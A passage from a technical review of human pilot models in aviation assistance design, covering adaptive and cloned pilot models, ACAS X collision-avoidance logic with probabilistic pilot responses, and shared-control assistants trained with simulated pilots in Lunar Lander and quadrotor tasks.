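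The proof no longer guarantees that the tracking error vanishes, only that it stays within a bound. Faster adaptation by the pilot lowers this bound but also shortens the longest reaction delay for which the proof holds.

Habboush and Yildiz tried the model, with a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds, on a simulated Boeing 747. They made the aircraft's dynamics unstable and, after 35 seconds, cut the effect of its elevator to 60%. With a fast-learning controller, the simulated pilot tracked the desired pitch well. When they reduced one of the controller's learning rates a hundredfold, tracking became much worse, and the pilot's commands oscillated rapidly between the stick's limits. A designer wants to find this kind of fault before a person flies the aircraft. They did not test the model with people, so it is uncertain whether human pilots would react the same way.

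In both models, only the gains adapt. Neither model represents a pilot who gives up on a target, hands over the task, or changes plan because an assistant has become helpful. Estimating online which type of pilot is flying is a separate problem.

### Using a pilot model to divide the work after a fault

Eraslan and colleagues used pilot models to decide what the pilot and the autopilot should each do when an aircraft's controls fail. They based the decision on capacity for manoeuvre, roughly how far the actuators are from their limits. An autopilot that is running out of room to move its control surfaces will soon be unable to respond to anything else.

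In one scheme, the autopilot flies until the pilot takes over. The pilot model tracks how quickly the remaining capacity is changing. It subtracts the average rate measured in simulated autopilot flights, divides by three standard deviations, and smooths the result to imitate human lag. When the smoothed value reaches 1, the simulated pilot takes control and adapts using Hess's rules.

To test this timing on people, the researchers sounded an alert at the time given by the model, immediately after the fault, or much later. Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, used a joystick to fly with a severe fault, and three flew with a mild one. The table shows their average tracking errors.

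| Fault | Alert | Simulated pilot's error | People's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Immediate | 319 | 354 |
| Severe | Model's choice, after 1.1 s | 318 | 348 |
| Severe | Late, after 5.5 s | 363 | 383 |
| Mild | Immediate | 297 | 236 |
| Mild | Model's choice, after 6.2 s | 243 | 217 |
| Mild | Late, after 10 s | 281 | 259 |

The autopilot alone did worst, with errors of 478 and 408. For the severe fault, the model ranked the conditions correctly and predicted errors 5% to 10% lower than people's. The difference between the immediate alert and the model's choice was not significant, although with the model's timing, error rose less in the ten seconds after the fault (26 against 82 on the researchers' measure). For the mild fault, the model predicted that a late alert would work better than an immediate one, but people did better with the immediate alert. With only three people, that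 could be chance. Because a sound told people when to act, the experiment tested whether the chosen moment was a good time to take over, but not whether pilots would notice the problem then.

In the other scheme, the autopilot keeps flying and the pilot supervises. The pilot uses a lever to set how much tracking performance to give up to keep the actuators away from their limits. Ten people from the earlier experiment supervised a simulated F-16 whose controls fell to 20% and then 15% of their normal effectiveness. Together, the person and autopilot tracked altitude and speed better than three autopilots working alone and kept more capacity in reserve.

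The human contribution is hard to isolate, though. The researchers had taught participants the best lever setting for each single fault. The autopilot also benefited from an estimate of the fault's severity. The pilot provides this estimate in the proposed scheme, but in the experiment the software supplied it, with a fixed error. One of the comparison autopilots had the same trade-off setting fixed at 50, while people could choose only from 1 to 20. A fairer comparison would include an autopilot with a sensible fixed setting from the same range as the participants'.

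### Fitting and cloning recorded pilots

Recorded flights can replace some of these assumptions. Bonner and Kirchner (2026), in *Human as an Actuator Dynamic Model Identification*, kept a simple equation but estimated its six parameters from recordings. In a simulator, a pilot moved a hovering quadcopter to a marker and stopped there in six 15-second runs, three at 10 metres and three at 20. The software searched for a single set of parameters that reproduced the quadcopter's position in all six runs, while requiring the simulated pilot to be stable and to stay within the stick's range.

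Fitting the model to the drone's position made a large difference. In one example, a model fitted only to the stick commands never brought the drone to the marker, but one fitted to the drone's motion did. Small errors in the commands add up as the drone moves, and fitting only the commands does not penalise the resulting error in position. A model used to train an assistant should match both the commands and the position, because the assistant takes the commands as input and two pilots can reach the same place with quite different stick movements. Bonner and Kirchner used the same six runs to fit the model and to illustrate its accuracy, so they did not establish how well it predicts new flights or other pilots.

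When a pilot's behaviour is too complex for a small equation, researchers can train a network. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) names behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning as two main approaches to learning from an expert. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals that would explain the expert's actions.

In *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control*, Sever, Demir and colleagues (2024) cloned two manoeuvres: the split-S, a half roll followed by a descending half loop, and the chandelle, a climbing turn that reverses direction. They had few recordings from expert pilots, so they used an automatic controller to repeat the recorded rotations on a simulated F-16 in 56 flights at different speeds and altitudes. This produced 39,480 samples. A network then learned to choose the controls from the last 50 samples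 of flight.

The clone drifted off course, a well-known weakness of the method. It had learned from the states in the demonstrations. A small mistake takes it slightly outside those states, where its next command is less reliable, so it drifts further. Suppose a clone has a 0.1% chance of error at each of 200 steps. It spends an average of 0.2 steps off course if it recovers immediately, compared with about 19 if it never recovers. Its accuracy on recorded data is the same in both cases, so that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how it will fly.

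Sever and colleagues used a version of dataset aggregation, or DAgger, to reduce the drift. The clone flies until its rotation rates stray too far from the desired ones, and then an automatic controller takes over and corrects the deviation. The software adds these flights to the training data and retrains the clone. Over two rounds, the average squared error in rotation rates fell from 0.154 to 0.011 in the split-S and from 0.015 to 0.005 in the chandelle, although the first round slightly increased the error in the chandelle.

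The researchers also transferred the repaired clone to another aircraft by freezing about 90% of the network's parameters and retraining the rest on a single demonstration. The clone then flew both manoeuvres, but it failed to complete them when the researchers made the aircraft heavier. They trained a second network by reinforcement learning to add corrections to the clone's controls, which let the clone fly the heavier aircraft without new demonstrations.

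This is a good way to obtain a competent simulated pilot, but that pilot may not fly like a person. Sever and colleagues say that their pilot model has nothing to do with human factors. Its recoveries come from an automatic controller, so an assistant that practised with it would not encounter a person's late or excessive corrections. Asking a person to supply the missing commands is also difficult, because they would lack the usual feedback from their own stick movements. It would probably be better to record people flying with a prototype assistant that sometimes disturbs them, since the data would then include human recoveries.

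A clone can also learn to repeat the last command, which predicts the recordings well because stick commands usually change little from one moment to the next. A clone that does this will miss the moments when a pilot decides to turn. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes the problem in a drone controller trained to imitate a planner. When the researchers withheld the last velocity command, the controller used the measured velocity instead. One remedy is to give extra weight to moments when the action changes. The clone of Sever and colleagues receives past control positions, so it could be vulnerable to the same problem.

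Which people to record depends on who will use the assistant. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises an earlier model, trained on ordinary flight simulator users, as unrealistic for real aircraft. Recordings of such users could be an advantage for an assistant meant to help beginners, as with Schaff and Walter's cloned novices.

### Why reinforcement learning exploits a clone's errors

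An assistant that trains with a cloned pilot learns to reach states that raise its score, whether by helping the pilot or by exploiting a flaw in the clone. Suppose the clone freezes whenever the aircraft banks unusually far, because no recording covers such a bank. An assistant that has to work around the pilot's commands could learn to bank that far so that it can fly without interference, whereas a human pilot would probably fight for control.

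Even small, random errors in the clone become a problem when the assistant chooses among many strategies. Imagine 1,000 strategies that would all score 10 with real pilots. If errors in the clone shift each score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2, the best-looking strategy will appear to score about 16.5 but will still score 10 with real pilots. In practice, choosing it can do harm, because strategies that depend on unusual states may also be dangerous.

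This argument follows from how reinforcement learning works, but little direct evidence from piloted flight supports it. In a related case, the cooking-game planner that relied on a clone got stuck in loops with a held-out model. A much lower score with a held-out clone than with the training clone is a warning sign. But two clones trained on similar recordings can be wrong in the same situations, so it helps to also test with a different kind of model, such as a crossover pilot model with a realistic delay.

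### Learning from pilots' preferences

Experts can often recognise good flying without being able to explain it. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that only asks an evaluator which of two simulated flights is better. It assumes that each flight has a hidden score G and that the evaluator usually prefers the higher one:

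$$P(j \text{ preferred to } i) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(\frac{G_i-G_j}{\beta}\right)}$$

The setting β controls how often the evaluator makes mistakes. If flight j scores one point more than the other flight and β is 1, the evaluator prefers it 73% of the time. The software estimates a score for each flight from these choices. It then builds a tree of readable rules that assigns a reward to each moment from features such as distance, roll and altitude. An agent learns to maximize that reward, its new flights provide more pairs to compare, and the process repeats.

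The rule trees were competitive with neural networks on following another jet, chasing one, and approaching a runway. However, no pilots took part; the researchers wrote formulas to generate the preferences, which contained no errors in the main experiments. The simulation also advanced in steps of about a second, far too long to capture the delays in the crossover calculation.

Preferences describe how an expert thinks an aircraft should fly, but an assistant has to cope with how its pilot actually flies. The preference-based method is therefore better suited to scoring how the pilot and assistant fly together than to simulating the pilot.

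### Matching the model to the task

When recordings are scarce but the pilots' typical errors are known, a hand-written program with adjustable delay, noise or skill can also serve as the pilot model. Many of the training experiments below use such a program.

| Task | Available data | Suitable model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether an assistant's lag or gain could cause oscillation | Aircraft response and approximate pilot delay | Crossover model, with actuator rate limits added | Leaves out goals and decisions |
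| Predicting one simple manoeuvre | Several recorded runs and a model of the vehicle | Small equation fitted to both commands and vehicle motion | May not fit other pilots or tasks |
| Testing a controller that adapts, or an aircraft with a fault | Equations for the aircraft and pilot delay | Adaptive pilot model of 2020, or of 2022 if the controller also adapts | Little or no validation with people |
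| Choosing when a pilot should take over | Actuator limits and simulated autopilot flights | Capacity-for-manoeuvre trigger with an adaptive pilot | Does not show that pilots would notice the fault unprompted |
| Training an assistant for tasks with hidden goals | Many recordings of the intended users, preferably with assistance on | Cloned pilot, with a separate held-out clone | Drifts in unfamiliar states, and training can exploit its errors |
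| Training an assistant with few or no recordings | Rough knowledge of typical human errors | Hand-written pilot with adjustable settings | Covers only the errors that its designers thought of |
| Judging the quality of flying | Experts' choices between pairs of flights | Reward learned from preferences | Does not imitate human delays or mistakes |

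## Optimising collision advice for pilots who may not respond

Large airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its intended successor is ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X). Both systems leave the flying to the pilot, so even a perfect instruction fails if the pilot ignores it or acts too late.

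The designers of ACAS X included an unreliable pilot in the model used to compute its advice. Before any flight, a computer applies dynamic programming to this model of the aircraft and pilot, calculating the best decision for every situation and storing the results in a table. The system therefore doesn't learn by practising with a simulated pilot, as the reinforcement learning assistants in later sections do.

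TCAS relies on hand-written rules. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines, and if they will pass too close, it compares a climb with a descent by assuming that the pilot waits exactly five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew also descended, following an air traffic controller's instructions. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) argues that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting the first crew's noncompliance and advising the second crew to climb. Engineers later added a rule for that situation. But such rules are hard to maintain, and *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos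 and colleagues, 2010) notes that nobody remembers the justification for some of them. It proposes that engineers build the models and let a computer derive the logic.

### From an encounter to a table of costs

*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) gives the clearest account of the pilot's part in collision avoidance. In its model, one aircraft has the collision avoidance system and the other, the intruder, does not. A near collision means the two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically.

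The system first advises the pilot to climb or descend at at least 1,500 feet per minute. It can later strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute, weaken it again, reverse its direction, or end it. Seven variables describe the state: the intruder's relative altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, three for the aircraft's horizontal positions and motion, and one for both the current advisory and the pilot's response to it.

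| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near collision | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.000001 |

With these costs, and ignoring any later changes to the advisory, a first advisory is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point. Without a cost for alerting, the system would alert constantly. Unnecessary alerts are already a problem with TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in some situations more than 80% of its alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

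The computer works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are horizontally close. At that moment, the cost is 1 if their altitudes differ by less than 100 feet and 0 otherwise. One second earlier, the expected cost of an advisory is its own cost plus the average cost of the states that could follow, weighted by their probabilities. The computer does this for every state and every advisory, then moves back another second:

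$$J_k(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\min_{a'} J_{k-1}(s',a')$$

J_k(s, a) is the expected cost of issuing advisory a in state s with k seconds left and choosing the best advisory every second after that. It corresponds to the value Q, but measures costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. C is the immediate cost, and T is the probability that the next state is s′. T includes the pilot model, so changing that model changes the expected cost of every advisory.

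Vertical advice does not affect horizontal motion, so the researchers split the problem into two tables. A single table covering every combination would need about 345 billion states. The first table holds the costs for about 472,000 vertical states. The second covers about 730,000 horizontal states and gives the probability that the aircraft will be horizontally close in one second, two seconds, and so on. In flight, the system uses those probabilities to average the costs from the first table, then picks the advisory with the lowest average.

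### A pilot who responds at random

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's simulated pilots have a 1/6 chance of starting to follow a new advisory immediately, and the same chance in each later second while the advisory stays on. The average delay is five seconds, as in TCAS, but the delay varies widely. A third of these pilots have not responded after five seconds, and 13% have not after ten.

Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and the intruder stays level. A pilot accelerating upward at a quarter of g needs about 5.5 seconds to reach a climb of 1,500 feet per minute and gain 100 feet. If the advisory comes 11 seconds before the aircraft meet, a pilot who always waits five seconds climbs clear just in time, but the random pilot does so only 67% of the time. Issuing the advisory 16 seconds ahead would raise that to 87%, but would also produce more unnecessary alerts, because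 the intruder has more time to move away on its own. There is no reason to build this extra time into logic designed for the pilot who always waits five seconds, because that pilot already climbs clear without it.

Kochenderfer and colleagues illustrate the opposite error with a simplified example. If the model assumes that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, the optimal policy is to issue no alert in the last five seconds, because an alert would incur a penalty without changing the outcome. If the model allows for some faster responses, a late alert can be worthwhile.

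The random pilot model is still crude. The most likely delay is zero, which is unrealistic for a human, and a pilot who has ignored an advisory for ten seconds is as likely to act in the next second as one who has just heard it. The chance of responding also doesn't depend on whether the pilot can see the other aircraft or has had a string of false alarms. Every simulated pilot follows the first advisory if it stays on long enough, so the model has no pilots who refuse outright.

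### When the advice changes

The researchers compared two versions of this pilot model. In the 13-state version, the pilot is following either the current advisory or none. The 49-state version adds the possibility that the pilot is still following an earlier advisory after the system changes its advice.

| Situation | 13-state pilot | 49-state pilot |
|---|---|---|
| First advisory | 1/6 chance of responding each second | Same |
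| System reverses a climb that the pilot is following | 1/4 chance of starting to descend, otherwise follows nothing | 1/4 chance of starting to descend, otherwise keeps following the climb |
| System ends the advisory | Stops following it at once | 3/4 chance of continuing to follow it |

Continuing in the original direction after the advice reverses is more dangerous than following no advice. The logic built for the 49-state pilot model therefore reverses its advice in a wider range of situations, to leave time for pilots who are slow to change direction.

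The models also differ in how the pilot responds to a stronger advisory. In the 13-state model, a pilot who is already descending as advised has a 3/4 chance of following no advisory at all once a stronger one is issued. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer plotted the best advisory for level aircraft with a pilot who is following a descend advisory. The 13-state logic never strengthened the advisory, but the 49-state logic sometimes did, because the pilot in that model would at least keep descending.

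The larger model took 11.5 minutes to solve instead of 2.5 and needed 560 megabytes of storage instead of 151.

### Inferring whether the pilot is complying

The system cannot observe directly whether the pilot has decided to comply, so it keeps a probability for each response state. It updates these probabilities every second from the aircraft's vertical speed:

$$b_t(s') \;\propto\; p(\dot h_t \mid \dot h_{t-1}, s')\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b_{t-1}(s)$$

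The sum predicts what the pilot is doing now from the previous probabilities and the pilot model. The first factor is the likelihood of the new vertical speed if the pilot is in state s′. The update uses Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of a drone pilot choosing between two platforms, except that the hidden quantity can change from one second to the next.

Suppose the aircraft is level and the system has just advised a climb. A pilot who complies adds about 8 feet per second to the vertical speed in one second, while a pilot who does not comply adds nothing on average. Random motion makes the change vary, and for simplicity we assume the same standard deviation, 3 feet per second, in both cases. The probability of compliance starts at 17%. If the vertical speed increases by 5 feet per second in the first second, the probability rises to 33%, and after a second such increase it rises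 to 66%. If the vertical speed does not change in the first second, the probability drops to 0.6%. It returns to 17% before the next measurement, because the pilot could start to respond at any time.

The system chooses an advisory by averaging the costs over the possible response states. Javdani and colleagues used the same shortcut for hidden goals. Because of this shortcut, the system never issues an advisory just to find out whether the pilot is responding.

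Nineteen seconds into one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.044 for a descend advisory, 0.046 for no advisory and 0.055 for a climb, so the system advised a descent. It strengthened the advisory two seconds later. The simulated pilot began to respond three seconds after that, and ten seconds later the system estimated the probability of compliance at 0.95. The aircraft passed 441 feet apart vertically. When TCAS handled the same encounter, it gave its first advisory six seconds later than the optimised logic, and a near collision followed.

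### Half a million encounters

For a broader test, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer simulated half a million encounters from a statistical model based on nine months of radar data. They paired four sets of logic with three simulated pilots: a predictable pilot with fixed delays and the two random ones. The table gives near collisions per 100,000 encounters.

| Pilot in the test | Logic for predictable pilot | Logic for 13-state pilot | Logic for 49-state pilot | TCAS |
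|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5.78 | 5.86 | 7.28 | 11.3 |
| 13-state | 14.0 | 7.19 | 7.86 | 26.9 |
| 49-state | 9.31 | 6.45 | 6.73 | 20.6 |

Logic built for the predictable pilot had a near-collision probability of 5.78 × 10⁻⁵ with that pilot and 1.40 × 10⁻⁴ with the unreliable 13-state pilot, an increase of 142%. Logic built for the 13-state pilot had a probability of 5.86 × 10⁻⁵ with the predictable pilot and 7.19 × 10⁻⁵ with the 13-state pilot. Planning for the unreliable pilot therefore roughly halved the risk with that pilot and raised it by about 1% with the predictable one. That increase is much smaller than the standard errors, which averaged about 10% of the estimates.

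The drawback was more frequent and more changeable advice. The 13-state logic issued advisories in 12.9% of encounters, compared with 11.5% for the logic built for a predictable pilot. With the predictable pilot, it also reversed its advice about twice as often, in 6.0 encounters per 10,000 compared with 2.8. Reversals remained rare, but pilots find them confusing.

Near collisions were also rare, so the small differences are unreliable. If every encounter counted equally, the 5.78 would represent only 29 near collisions. The 14.0 and 7.19 would represent about 70 and 36, a difference too large to be due to chance.

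The 49-state logic did no better than the 13-state logic, even with the 49-state pilot. Allowing for an uncertain delay seems to have mattered more than modelling exactly what pilots do when advice changes. All the simulated pilots had the same average delays, so this conclusion applies only to pilots with similar delays. In Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's results with the 13-state pilot, the 49-state logic strengthened its advice in 3.8% of encounters, against 4.3% for the 13-state logic. They write, however, that the 49-state logic did so more often, as the policy plots suggested.

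TCAS issued advisories in 47.5% of encounters but still had about twice as many near collisions as the 13-state logic with the predictable pilot, and nearly four times as many with the 13-state pilot. The comparison probably overstates the new logic's advantage, because the simulation had no realistic sensor noise and many TCAS rules exist to compensate for such noise.

### From research logic to ACAS X

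Logic that prevents near collisions may still give advice that pilots won't accept. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes fifteen months spent tuning the penalties in the logic, over nine versions. The first three versions issued fewer alerts than TCAS but more instructions to climb or descend, which disrupt a flight more than instructions to level off. The team raised the general penalty for alerting and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. The final version cut collision risk by 59%, total alerts by 50% and disruptive alerts by 28% compared with TCAS. However, the team measured these gains with a standard pilot response, so they are little evidence of how well the logic works when pilots respond slowly or not at all.

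ACAS X is now a family of systems for different aircraft.

| Version | Intended use | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners and other large aeroplanes | Approved US standard since 2020, but no certified commercial product as of about March |
| ACAS Xo | Special operations, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways | Shares the ACAS Xa standard |
| ACAS Xu | Large uncrewed aircraft | US equipment standards released in March |
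| ACAS Xr | Helicopters | Standard still in development as of about March |

According to Maggard's 2023 presentation, *Collision Avoidance Systems*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022, and nobody had applied to certify an ACAS Xa product by the time of the presentation. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported around March 2026 that the FAA had still not certified a commercial version of ACAS X. An EU regulation of February 2025 (EUR-Lex) recognises ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1, the version airlines use now.

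Interest in the newer system grew after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. TCAS warned the airliner's crew of traffic but did not tell them to climb or descend, because it withholds such instructions near the ground. ACAS Xa currently has the same altitude limits. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reports that in simulations of the accident, lowering these limits to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) describes a bill that would start the process of requiring ACAS Xa on airliners. Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, reports that by November 2026 lawmakers had agreed to require civilian aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots nearby traffic.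 ACAS X needs the same data. Lawmakers had not yet settled the rules for military aircraft or passed the bill.

The pilot assumptions in the current versions are only partly public. Kochenderfer and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the model behind ACAS X gave some probability to a wide range of response delays. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, confirms that ACAS Xa uses a probabilistic pilot model and that ACAS Xu is based on largely the same principles. But the published standards leave out the decision models and penalties used to produce the tables, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether the current versions still use the 1/6 chance or anything like it.

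Safety studies usually assume instead that pilots behave like the standard pilot of the International Civil Aviation Organization, who responds to a first advisory after 5 seconds and to later ones after 2.5 seconds, accelerating at 0.25 or 0.35 g. Some studies add pilots who never respond. Real pilots comply less consistently, and a later section covers how much that changes the estimated risk.

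One of Stroeve's simulations shows why a fixed delay plus occasional refusal is not enough. Two descending aircraft with ACAS Xa turned towards each other. They passed 659 feet apart vertically when both pilots responded in the standard way, and still 450 feet apart when one pilot never responded. In another run, that pilot responded late to an instruction to level off. By then, ACAS Xa had issued a climb advisory to the other aircraft. Just as the late pilot began to comply, the system reversed that pilot's advisory to a descent, leading to a near collision.

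## Training an assistant against one simulated pilot

The designers of ACAS X could list a few advisories and estimate how pilots respond to each. Such a list is hard to write when pilot and assistant steer together, because commands arrive many times a second. Researchers therefore usually train the assistant with a simulated pilot. Reddy and colleagues set out the basic procedure in 2018. Most later methods change one part of it, and *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) still uses it as a baseline.

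### The basic procedure

The main test was Lunar Lander, a video game in which the pilot lands a small spacecraft between two flags. The pilot can fire the left thruster, the right one or neither, with the main engine on or off, for a total of six actions. The flags move each game, and only the pilot can see them.

1. Add the pilot's command to the assistant's input. The network receives eight numbers describing the spacecraft's position, motion and contact with the ground, together with the pilot's current command. It outputs a value for each of the six actions.
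2. Split the reward in two. The general part penalises speed and tilt, which are dangerous wherever the pilot wants to land. The task part comes at the end: a large reward for landing between the flags, or a large penalty for crashing or flying off the screen. In a real task, the pilot could supply this part by pressing a button.
3. Pretrain without a pilot, so that the assistant learns to fly steadily before it takes up anyone's time.
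4. Fine-tune with a pilot. The software stores what happens in each flight and updates the network between flights, because updating it during a flight can make the controls lag.

Each update moves the value of the action taken towards the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q(s_t,u_t,a_t)\;\longrightarrow\; r_t+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},u_{t+1},a')$$

Here u is the pilot's command. The training pilot's habits affect the values through the next command, u_{t+1}.

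### How much error to tolerate

The tolerance decides which actions remain available before the assistant picks the one most similar to the pilot's command. Similarity is a count of how many parts of the command match, steering and main engine. An action a survives if

$$Q(a)-Q_{\min}\;\ge\;(1-\text{tolerance})\,\bigl(Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}\bigr)$$

Suppose four actions have values of −10, 2, 6 and 8, and the pilot asks for the one worth 2. Subtracting the minimum gives 0, 12, 16 and 18. With a tolerance of 0.5, an action needs at least 9, so the assistant accepts the pilot's request. With a tolerance of 0.2, an action needs at least 14.4, so the assistant rejects the request. It then takes whichever of the two remaining actions is more like the request, even if that is the one with the lower value. A tolerance of 0 allows only the best action, and a tolerance of 1 allows any action.

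The subtraction is necessary because values can be negative. If the best action had a value of −2 and the tolerance were 0.5, the threshold without subtraction would be −1, and even the best action would fall below it.

Because the rule subtracts the minimum value, it is most lenient towards mediocre commands when some other action would be disastrous, for instance close to the ground. If the worst action had a value of −100 instead of −10, the adjusted values would be 0, 102, 106 and 108. With a tolerance of 0.2, the threshold would be 86.4 and the pilot's request would now pass, although the original values of that request and the best action had not changed.

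### Three flawed pilots

Reddy and colleagues first trained an agent that could see the flags. It landed between them in 72% of games and crashed in 3%. They then made two flawed versions of it and wrote a third pilot by hand:

- The laggy pilot repeats its previous action with a probability of 85% at each step. At 50 steps per second, it holds each choice for about 0.13 seconds on average, and sometimes much longer.
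- The noisy pilot takes a random action 30% of the time, like someone pressing the wrong key.
- The sensor pilot fires the side thruster that pushes it towards the flags and never uses the main engine. It shows where it wants to go but makes no attempt to stay in the air.

| Pilot | Landed alone | Crashed alone | Landed with assistant | Crashed with assistant | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
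| Sensor | 0% | 100% | 6% | 65% | 0.2 |
| Laggy | 15% | 75% | 29% | 19% | 0.8 |
| Noisy | 15% | 70% | 24% | 16% | 0.5 |
| None (assistant alone) | – | – | 3% | 16% | 0 |

The laggy and noisy pilots did better with the assistant than either they or the assistant did alone. Most of the benefit was fewer crashes, but the pairs still landed far less often than the agent that could see the flags.

In a separate experiment that varied the tolerance, 0 worked best for the sensor pilot and about 0.5 for the laggy and noisy pilots. The sensor pilot's commands help the assistant infer the goal, but carrying them out crashes the spacecraft. The laggy and noisy pilots' commands are often good actions, so overriding them can hurt performance.

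### Training with one pilot and flying with another

An assistant trained with one pilot might be of little use to another. To check this, Reddy and colleagues trained one assistant with each pilot and tested every assistant with all the pilots, for 100 games per pair. The table gives the percentage of successful landings.

| Trained with | Tested with no pilot | Tested with sensor | Tested with laggy | Tested with noisy |
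|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 2% | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| Sensor | 18% | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Laggy | 0% | 0% | 31% | 23% |
| Noisy | 10% | 10% | 38% | 21% |

The sensor pilot needed an assistant that had trained with it. Its 46% is far above the 6% in the earlier table, perhaps because the researchers adjusted the reward to suit this pilot, as they did when they varied the tolerance.

For the laggy pilot, the choice of training partner hardly mattered. An assistant trained without a pilot achieved 29%, against 31% for the one trained with the laggy pilot. With 100 games per pair, gaps of up to about 13 points could be chance, so even the 38% may not be a real improvement. The similar results are evidence against the idea that an assistant always needs a human-like partner in training. The tolerance rule may explain them, because it passes on many of the pilot's commands even though the assistant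 trained without a pilot had never received any command except "do nothing".

Training without a pilot worked much less well for the noisy pilot, who landed in 4% of games with that assistant and 15% alone.

Schaff and Walter ran a larger version of this test in 2020, with 1,000 games per pair and continuous thrust. Their assistant adds small corrections to the pilot's command. They used a laggy pilot that repeated actions 80% of the time, a noisy pilot that acted at random 50% of the time, and clones of human novices.

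| Assistant trained with | Laggy pilot: landed / crashed | Noisy pilot: landed / crashed | Cloned novices: landed / crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 39% / 57% | 20% / 79% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Laggy pilot | 55% / 40% | 49% / 50% | 0.9% / 98.8% |
| Noisy pilot | 83% / 7% | 87% / 4% | 15% / 48% |
| Cloned novices | 62% / 29% | 60% / 16% | 0.3% / 1.5% |

The assistant trained with the noisy pilot helped the laggy pilot far more than the assistant trained with the laggy pilot did. Schaff and Walter suspect that the noisy pilot's random actions exposed the assistant to a wider range of situations. But only the assistant trained with the clones could reliably keep the clones from crashing, which suggests that beginners' flying differs from expert flying in ways that simple errors like lag and noise don't capture.

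An assistant can also hinder even the pilot it trained with. In a simulated quadrotor task, the laggy pilot reached the target in 68% of its solo flights but only 6% of flights with the assistant trained for it, although crashes fell from 23% to 1%. The assistant was rewarded only for flying safely, and it had learned to hold the drone so steady that the pilot could rarely reach the target.

### What happened with people

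Reddy and colleagues then tested their method on 12 people, who each played 30 games of Lunar Lander alone and 30 with an assistant. The researchers used a tolerance of 0.6 while the player was pressing a key and 0 otherwise. They also made the spacecraft's legs stronger because people found the normal game too hard.

All 12 players landed more often and crashed less often with the assistant than without it. They found it good at preventing crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and felt that it steadied the spacecraft too much, which slowed the descent. Every player working with the assistant also succeeded more often than the assistant did alone, but crashed significantly more often. A likely reason is that the assistant on its own had no information about where to land. In the simulations, about four-fifths of its solo games ended with neither a crash nor a landing between the flags, and hovering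 until time runs out easily avoids a crash.

That explanation does not work as well for the quadrotor test with four people. The assistant's input included the landing pad's position and left out only the object that the camera had to face. A crash meant landing off the pad or flying out of bounds. The teams again succeeded more often than the assistant alone but also crashed more often, so here the pilots' commands probably did introduce errors. If avoiding crashes matters more than finishing the task, a designer should compare the team with the assistant alone as well as with the unaided pilot.

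The quadrotor test also involved less sharing of control than the method's description suggests. The tolerance was 1 while the pilot pressed a key, which gave the pilot full control, and 0 otherwise, which gave the pilot none. The pilot and the assistant were therefore trading control, in Sheridan and Verplank's sense. This makes it less surprising that pilots tended to aim the camera first and then let go.

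Neither study included an assistant that was only pretrained, so the results show that the whole procedure helped people, but not how much of the benefit came from fine-tuning with each person.

### Making the smallest correction

Schaff and Walter's correction method needs neither a short list of actions nor a reward that depends on the pilot's goal. Training makes the correction a_r as small as possible, on condition that the expected general reward J stays above a required level d:

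$$\min_{\pi_r}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_r\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_r)\ge d$$

A weight λ balances safety against keeping corrections small during training. It grows while the pilot and assistant together fly too dangerously and shrinks once they meet the safety requirement. Safety makes up λ/(1 + λ) of the training signal, and keeping corrections small makes up the rest. At λ = 9, for example, safety makes up 90%.

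Training takes 100 million time steps, which would be about 23 days of continuous play at the game's normal speed, so the method still depends on simulated pilots. The researchers went somewhat beyond a single simulated pilot by cloning nine people for Lunar Lander and 14 for the quadrotor task, and switching between the clones at random about once every 1,000 steps.

Sixteen people tried the clone-trained assistant, with no fine-tuning, in Lunar Lander and landed successfully 90% of the time on average. Schaff and Walter put the success rates of the earlier study's players at between 30% and 80%, though the two studies used different versions of the game. The assistant also helped people fly to a floating target, a task it had not trained for.

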